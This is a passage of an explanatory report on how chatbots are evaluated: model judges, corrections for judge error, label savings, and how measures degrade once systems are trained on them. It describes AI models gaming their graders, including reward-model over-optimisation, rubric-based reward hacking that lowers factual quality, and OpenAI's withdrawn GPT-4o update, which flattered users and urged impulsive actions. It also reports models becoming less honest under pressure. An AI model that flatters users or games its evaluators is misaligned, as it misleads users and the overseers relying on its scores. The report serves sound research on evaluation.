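Marking every reasonable answer takes raters more effort, but a developer who already has a large set of forced choices doesn't have to start again. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how response sets turn into forced choices, and judges picked using that estimate were almost as good. If a developer has only forced choices, the paper recommends comparing the full distribution of people's answers with the judge's, using a measure closely related to cross-entropy.

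### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

When each answer does have one correct label, a developer can correct for a judge's known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Here θ is the true share of good answers, p is the share that the judge passed, q₁ is the share of good answers it marks correctly, and q₀ is the share of bad answers it marks correctly. If a judge passes 70% of a chatbot's answers and marks 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones correctly, the true rate is

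(0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%

Counting gives the same result. Of 100 answers, 60 are good, and the judge passes 54 of them. It also passes 16 of the 40 bad answers, for a total of 70.

This judge's raw score is too high for any chatbot whose true rate is below 80% and too low for any chatbot above it. The judge also shrinks the differences between chatbots. It passes 75% of the answers from a chatbot whose true rate is 70%, so a chatbot at 80% appears to lead by five points instead of ten.

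The developer has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from answers that both people and the judge have graded, which can add a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a person grades 200 of the chatbot's answers and finds 120 good. Even if the judge then grades a million more, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 11 points. The person's grades alone give 60% with a margin of 7 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when their method gives a more reliable estimate than human grades alone. They also suggest having people grade a few good and a few bad answers first, then deciding which kind needs more human grades.

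The formula is more useful when the human labels come from another test. It still works if that test had a different mix of good and bad answers, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates. A judge that favours its own outputs breaks this condition. In the example with two equally accurate chatbots, suppose the developer measured the judge's error rates on the rival's answers and used them to correct both scores. The rival's score would correctly fall from 70 to 60, but the other chatbot's would fall only from 78 to 76. The correction would widen a false lead from eight points to sixteen.

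Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, consider a developer who wants to certify that a chatbot fails less than a given share of the time, with at most a 5% chance of certifying one that doesn't meet the limit. They convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on how many answers the judge may flag, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the judge's errors. Take a limit of 25%, 100 human labels, 10,000 judged answers, and a judge that flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. By their formulas, a chatbot has about an even chance of passing at these true failure rates:

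| Evidence | True failure rate with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 18% |
| With the judge, error rates estimated from those 100 labels | 19% |
| With the judge, error rates known exactly | 24% |

A developer who knew the judge's error rates could certify many more of the chatbots that meet the limit. Most of that advantage is lost when the developer has to estimate the rates from 100 labels. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments.

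Both methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that some rule has already settled their disagreements. For advice about leftovers, a developer would measure one set of error rates with the restaurant inspector's labels and another with the home cook's. Each corrected score would estimate the share of replies that the person who supplied the labels would have passed.

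### How many human labels a judge can save

Other methods use the judge's grades to sharpen an estimate based on human ones, and rely on the judge only as far as the two tend to match. If the judge can grade unlimited answers, the best such method makes n human labels worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human's marks and the judge's. For the judge that marks 90% of good answers and 60% of bad ones correctly, ρ² is about 0.29 when 60% of answers are good. The 200 human labels are then worth about 280, which is a real but modest saving.

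Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no method of correcting a model judge's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the chatbot it grades.

For example, suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a model judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. If the judge's ten mistakes are passing the ten bad answers, it passes everything and provides no information. It is much more useful if it flags all ten bad answers and wrongly flags ten good ones. But then only half of the flagged answers are bad, and a person still has to find out which. In this case ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human labels are worth 180. If the chatbot and the judge become more accurate at the same pace, that number approaches 200 without reaching it.

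The limit matters most for the newest chatbots, because a developer may have no judge more accurate than the system it is testing. A judge that has a reliable answer key, or can run the code it is grading, may well be more accurate than the chatbot, in which case the limit does not apply. Halving the number of labels would still be valuable when each one takes a physician's time, but Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were smaller than the limit allows.

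### Repeated runs and panels of judges

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same pair of responses, because language models choose their words partly at random. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight pairs, but departed from its usual verdict more than 20% of the time on eight others. Setting the models to choose their words without randomness reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

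These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality. When the judges graded each response separately on a scale from 1 to 10, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. In a forced choice, a judge has to pick a winner even when its own grades barely differ. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also measured how much judges vary between runs, across several tasks and benchmarks.

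Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict makes the result more repeatable. Yagubyan found that it took 11 runs, on average, to reproduce the verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability. Repetition doesn't make the result more correct, though, because a judge that always picks the longer response will give the same verdict in every run, even when the shorter one is better.

Different judges disagree more. The two judges in Yagubyan's study, both from OpenAI, reached the same majority verdict on 76% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.51. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from different developers. In one set of about 300 requests, which included requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Llama rated 81% safe and Gemma 13%, mostly because Gemma put the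 majority in a middle category for requests with both harmless and harmful uses.

The models also disagreed about the responses. Claude Haiku marked most of them as unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice in a regulated field. The other five marked most of them as safe. More runs would not settle whether "safe" rules out all financial advice or only bad financial advice. Someone has to decide that and write it into the prompt.

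A judge can be unreliable even when its raw agreement is high, as with human raters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated responses into five other languages and asked each judge whether the chatbot had refused to answer. On the requests for advice, Gemma's verdicts matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.00. Almost every verdict was "no", so the test could not show whether Gemma would recognise a refusal in Hindi or Arabic.

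Some evaluators have a panel of models vote. As with human raters, this works best when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three judges marks 80% of the criteria in a rubric correctly. If all three get the same 10% wrong and their other errors are independent, the majority is right about 87% of the time. Adding more judges who also get that 10% wrong could not raise this above 90%.

Models grading with a rubric could share errors of this kind. For example, a criterion might require that a response tell a patient which symptoms need urgent care. If the response says only "see a doctor if you are worried", several models may give it the point because it mentions seeing a doctor. The panel would then agree unanimously on the wrong verdict, and the developer could discover this only by comparing some of the panel's verdicts with a careful person's.

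It may help to combine measures that work in different ways. Subasic and colleagues trained several programs to predict human ratings from model judges' verdicts and simpler measures of how much two texts share words or meaning. The best program's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings of content, compared with 0.58 for the best single measure and 0.40 for the best model judge. On conversations from a public arena, however, its correlation fell to 0.23, lower than for most of the single measures. A simpler combination, linear regression, had a correlation of 0.59 on the original data and 0.50 on the arena conversations. A developer who trains such a program on one group's ratings should recheck it before using it elsewhere.

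### Predicting how people will disagree

A model judge could also predict how people's labels would be distributed, for instance that 60% of people would call a comment toxic. Developers could then keep human raters for the disputed items and use the model for the rest.

Running a model judge many times does not predict how people will split, because the model might label a comment "toxic" 50 times in a row when people divide 60 to 40 on it. The developer has to ask the model directly for the split, or ask it to predict how particular people would answer.

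Models are not yet very good at standing in for human judges. The best systems in the Learning With Disagreements competition barely beat a simple baseline on irony, even though they could learn from raters' earlier answers. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models without giving them repeated human labels to learn from. The models struggled to predict disagreement, and the kind of reasoning models learn from training on checkable questions made their predictions worse, although it improves performance on many other tasks.

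The reward used in that training may explain this. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic and the answer key contains one randomly chosen person's answer. A model that always answers "toxic" gets the reward 60% of the time. One that answers "toxic" 60% of the time, as people do, gets it only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Training therefore favours a single confident answer even when people are divided. If this is the cause, reasoning itself may not be the obstacle, and a developer could reward a model for estimating the split accurately instead. That would require data in which many people had labelled each item.

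Even perfectly predicting which items raters will disagree on might not save much human work. In the conversations that Subasic and colleagues collected, all five raters agreed on only about 25% of items. A developer who used the model judge only for those items would still need human raters for about 75%.

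## Do measures keep their meaning once systems are trained on them?

A developer can check a model judge against people and then train a chatbot on the judge's grades. But the check covers only responses the chatbot wrote before training, and training changes its responses. Training favours whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. A judge that was right about nine responses in ten at the start may therefore be right about far fewer at the end. User votes, rubrics and software tests have the same weakness. The general problem, known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

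### How selection favours error

Any imperfect score is the sum of two parts:

score = true quality + error

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much quality to expect from a high score. If quality Q and error E are independent, follow bell curves and both average zero, a response with score s has an expected quality of

s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

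where Var is the variance. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of one point and a developer keeps the best-scoring of 100 responses. That response will score about 3.5 points above average, but it will be only about 1.8 points better. The rest of its lead is error that happened to be in its favour.

Error of this kind exaggerates improvement without reversing it, because a higher score still means higher expected quality. Quality falls only if higher scores stop predicting higher quality for unusual responses. Suppose raters compared replies about leftovers, each 10 to 80 words long, and usually preferred the longer ones because the short ones left something out. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to score longer replies higher. Training against it might then produce 600-word replies, far longer than any the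 raters saw. The reward model would still score them highly, though someone who wants a quick answer would much prefer 80 words.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen this happen, but measuring it takes a huge number of human labels, because someone must judge the true quality of the responses at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by having a large reward model play the part of the human raters:

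1. The large model, which they called the gold model, picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its choices.
3. They optimised a language model's responses against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.
4. They scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

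The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. When they kept the best of n responses, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from what the model normally writes. α is how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors take over. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the formula gives:

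| Responses to choose from (n) | 10 | 148 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In this experiment the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't raise the gold score that the model could reach at a given distance. The formula also implies that training a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage would help, which gives developers another reason to keep collecting comparisons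 of their current chatbot's responses.

The main limitation is that the gold model only stands in for people. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a gold score that copies their choices will go up as the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this kind of error, so it could understate the problem for chatbots trained on real people's preferences.

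Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with these methods, measured against GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. This suggests that after one known error is removed, the chatbot can still learn to exploit others.

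### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

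OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the user ratings make up 10% of the reward, the frank answer gets the higher reward, 0.77 to 0.62. If they make up half, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.65, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

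OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the offline and A/B test results looked good.

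The A/B test was a poor check on this error because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will become more flattering and also do well in a test that counts those ratings. The expert testers were useful because they were looking for something other than user approval.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company then decided to:

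- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model
- consider an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback

These are sensible responses, but they depend on someone noticing a fault that OpenAI does not measure. The diagnosis is also OpenAI's own, and the company does not report an experiment that removed only the new signal.

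OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, pointed out that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. That is a good argument for letting users choose how warm a chatbot is, but a weaker one for letting them choose whether it encourages impulsive decisions, because the users who chose this may be the ones it harms most.

### Picking the best score on a leaderboard

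A company can exploit errors in a measure without any training, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the private versions tested on the Arena leaderboard between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

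To see how much luck affected scores, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish still benefits from the noise.

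The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an analysis that Arena cited, attributes the larger figure to an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary.

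Arena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. In a simple calculation with 50 identical versions and 3,000 votes each, the luckiest version scores about 14 points too high. With 27 versions and 1,000 votes each, the minimum for a public score, the error is about 22 points. That is nearly the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026, so it could matter a great deal until enough new votes come in.

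If the versions really differ, new votes will not remove the advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, because testing helps companies find their best models. But testing favors the version voters like best, and they may like it partly for its length, formatting or flattery. New votes correct for luck in the old ones, but not for a taste that most voters share, because that taste will influence the new votes just as much.

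Meta submitted a different version of Llama 4 to Arena from the one it released to the public. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version. Willison later complained that Arena's first reply to the paper had skipped over the cherry-picking, which also hides useful information about how a company's other attempts performed.

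Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply to the paper, it promised to mark scores as provisional if a company had tested more than ten versions at once. By September, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) applied a similar mark to any model whose votes were cast before its release, and provided for a public list of retired models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also requires companies that want a score for a model not yet available elsewhere to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger measures, a cap on private versions (three at a time, for example) and publication of every score. The 2026 rules include neither, and Arena still sends the results of private tests only to the company whose model was tested.

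Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena's data by raising its share of the training data from zero to 70% while keeping the amount of training fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts drawn from the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Still, training doubled the model's score on one benchmark without improving it much on other tasks.

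### Satisfying a rubric without answering better

Rubrics seem harder to exploit than votes because each criterion is specific. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions in medicine and science. A single model judged responses against the rubrics during training, and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same responses.

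The researchers compared two training judges against a panel of three models. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, agreed with the panel on 76% to 83% of criteria before training, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and counted how many all three panel models rejected. They also had strong models rate the responses from 1 to 7 without a rubric.

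| Training judge | Subject | New credits the whole panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no trend | −0.31 |

With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The model trained on medicine with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This decline adds to the doubt about Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench gains, which relied on the same judge.

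The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases the response met only part of a criterion, such as warning about bleeding when the criterion also required the signs to watch for. In 35% the judge gave credit for something the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

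Quality fell even when the judge applied the rubric well, a separate problem shown in the last column of the table. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. Training had improved completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 points, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

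A likely reason is that 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded a response for including something, and only 9% depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Listing ten facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer can be false, bloated or irrelevant. Training a chatbot on such a list rewards it for mentioning everything. HealthBench is less lopsided, but about three-quarters of its points also reward inclusion.

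The experiment used another set of models as its reference, and these could share mistakes with the training judges. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. However, the usual bias of model judges towards longer responses cannot explain the result, because here they preferred the shorter ones.

A stronger judge was the most effective remedy in these experiments. It roughly halved the loss of quality in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They showed the chatbot the rubric, had it write ten responses to each question, and calculated how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This likelihood correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs. With the weaker judge, the likelihood peaked in mid-training, while the judge's own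 scores were still rising. However, it measures only how well the chatbot has absorbed the rubric, so it cannot be used to detect whether the rubric omits something important.

Other researchers have proposed changes to the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. If all criteria have equal weight and the number left out is fixed, a response's average reward is the same as under the full rubric, so this method can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) is instead designed to repair rubrics before training, which could add missing penalties if the process detects the gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for what a response should avoid, but did not test this.

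Remedies are hard to compare because a real judge has many biases that nobody has listed. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted a known bias in a judge so they could see when a chatbot started to exploit it. They also tried using an AI agent to find that moment from the training records.

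### Do gains on checkable questions carry over?

Developers could avoid many of these problems by training only on mathematics and code, where errors in the reward are rarer. But most users want help with other tasks, so this works only if the improvement carries over to those tasks.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, looked for this in conversations about grief, loneliness and other personal troubles. They tested 49 models released over 24 months. Another model played the person in distress, and model judges scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on qualities such as advice restraint (knowing when not to give advice). The leading models did worst on advice restraint. Scores for it generally improved from one model to the next, but fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

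The average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32 points, because a large drop in one score has little effect on the average. Telling GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its restraint score by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. Evidently the model could still show restraint, but its default behaviour had changed.

This is evidence that newer models do not improve in every respect, but it does not show that training on checkable questions caused the drop. Turning extended reasoning on or off in 11 models made no clear difference. The scores are also uncertain. On an existing set of human support conversations, their rank correlation with people's ratings was about 0.40, and only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Some people who describe a problem want advice, and they might well consider GPT-5 the better listener.

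Results on other kinds of work are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking made major factual errors much less often than GPT-4o in real ChatGPT conversations. On GDPval's professional tasks, the best model's rate of wins and ties rose from under half to over two-thirds by December 2025. But Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest under pressure. Ni and colleagues found that reasoning learned from checkable questions made models worse at predicting how people would disagree.

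Factual accuracy and professional work have improved alongside mathematics and code, but honesty and restraint have improved less consistently. None of these results concerns fiction or other creative writing. Nearly all of them compare finished models, which developers trained on many kinds of data. To isolate the effect of training on checkable questions, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with those questions and one without, and have people judge both on advice and writing.

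### Which measures hold up best

The studies of over-optimisation used different models, tasks and references, so their results cannot be used to rank measures. Within single experiments, the scores from larger reward models and stronger judges stayed closer to the reference under optimisation than those from smaller or weaker ones. Both comparisons used other models as the reference and included no human votes or answer key.

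Answer keys and proof checkers probably remain the most reliable measures after training, at least on the questions they cover, because they give no extra credit for persuasiveness or padding. Software tests are less reliable, since a system can learn any shortcut that passes. User votes seem the most vulnerable to flattery and confident mistakes, and collecting more votes does not help if voters share the same weakness. Rubrics are vulnerable mainly because of what they leave out.

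There is less evidence on balanced approval. The study that found Community Notes about vaccines to be highly accurate predates X's AI writer, which was trained on what raters found helpful. Requiring approval from both sides should make partisan flattery less effective, but it does not protect against false claims that appeal to both sides.

To compare the measures directly, researchers would train copies of one chatbot on each for the same length of time, then have people who took no part in the training judge the results. The choice of judges would still matter. Suppose training makes replies half a point better for 80% of users and a full point worse for the other 20%. Average quality rises by 0.2 points, so a graph of the average would show no sign of over-optimisation. Researchers would need to plot each group's ratings separately to see that training had gone too far for the 20%.
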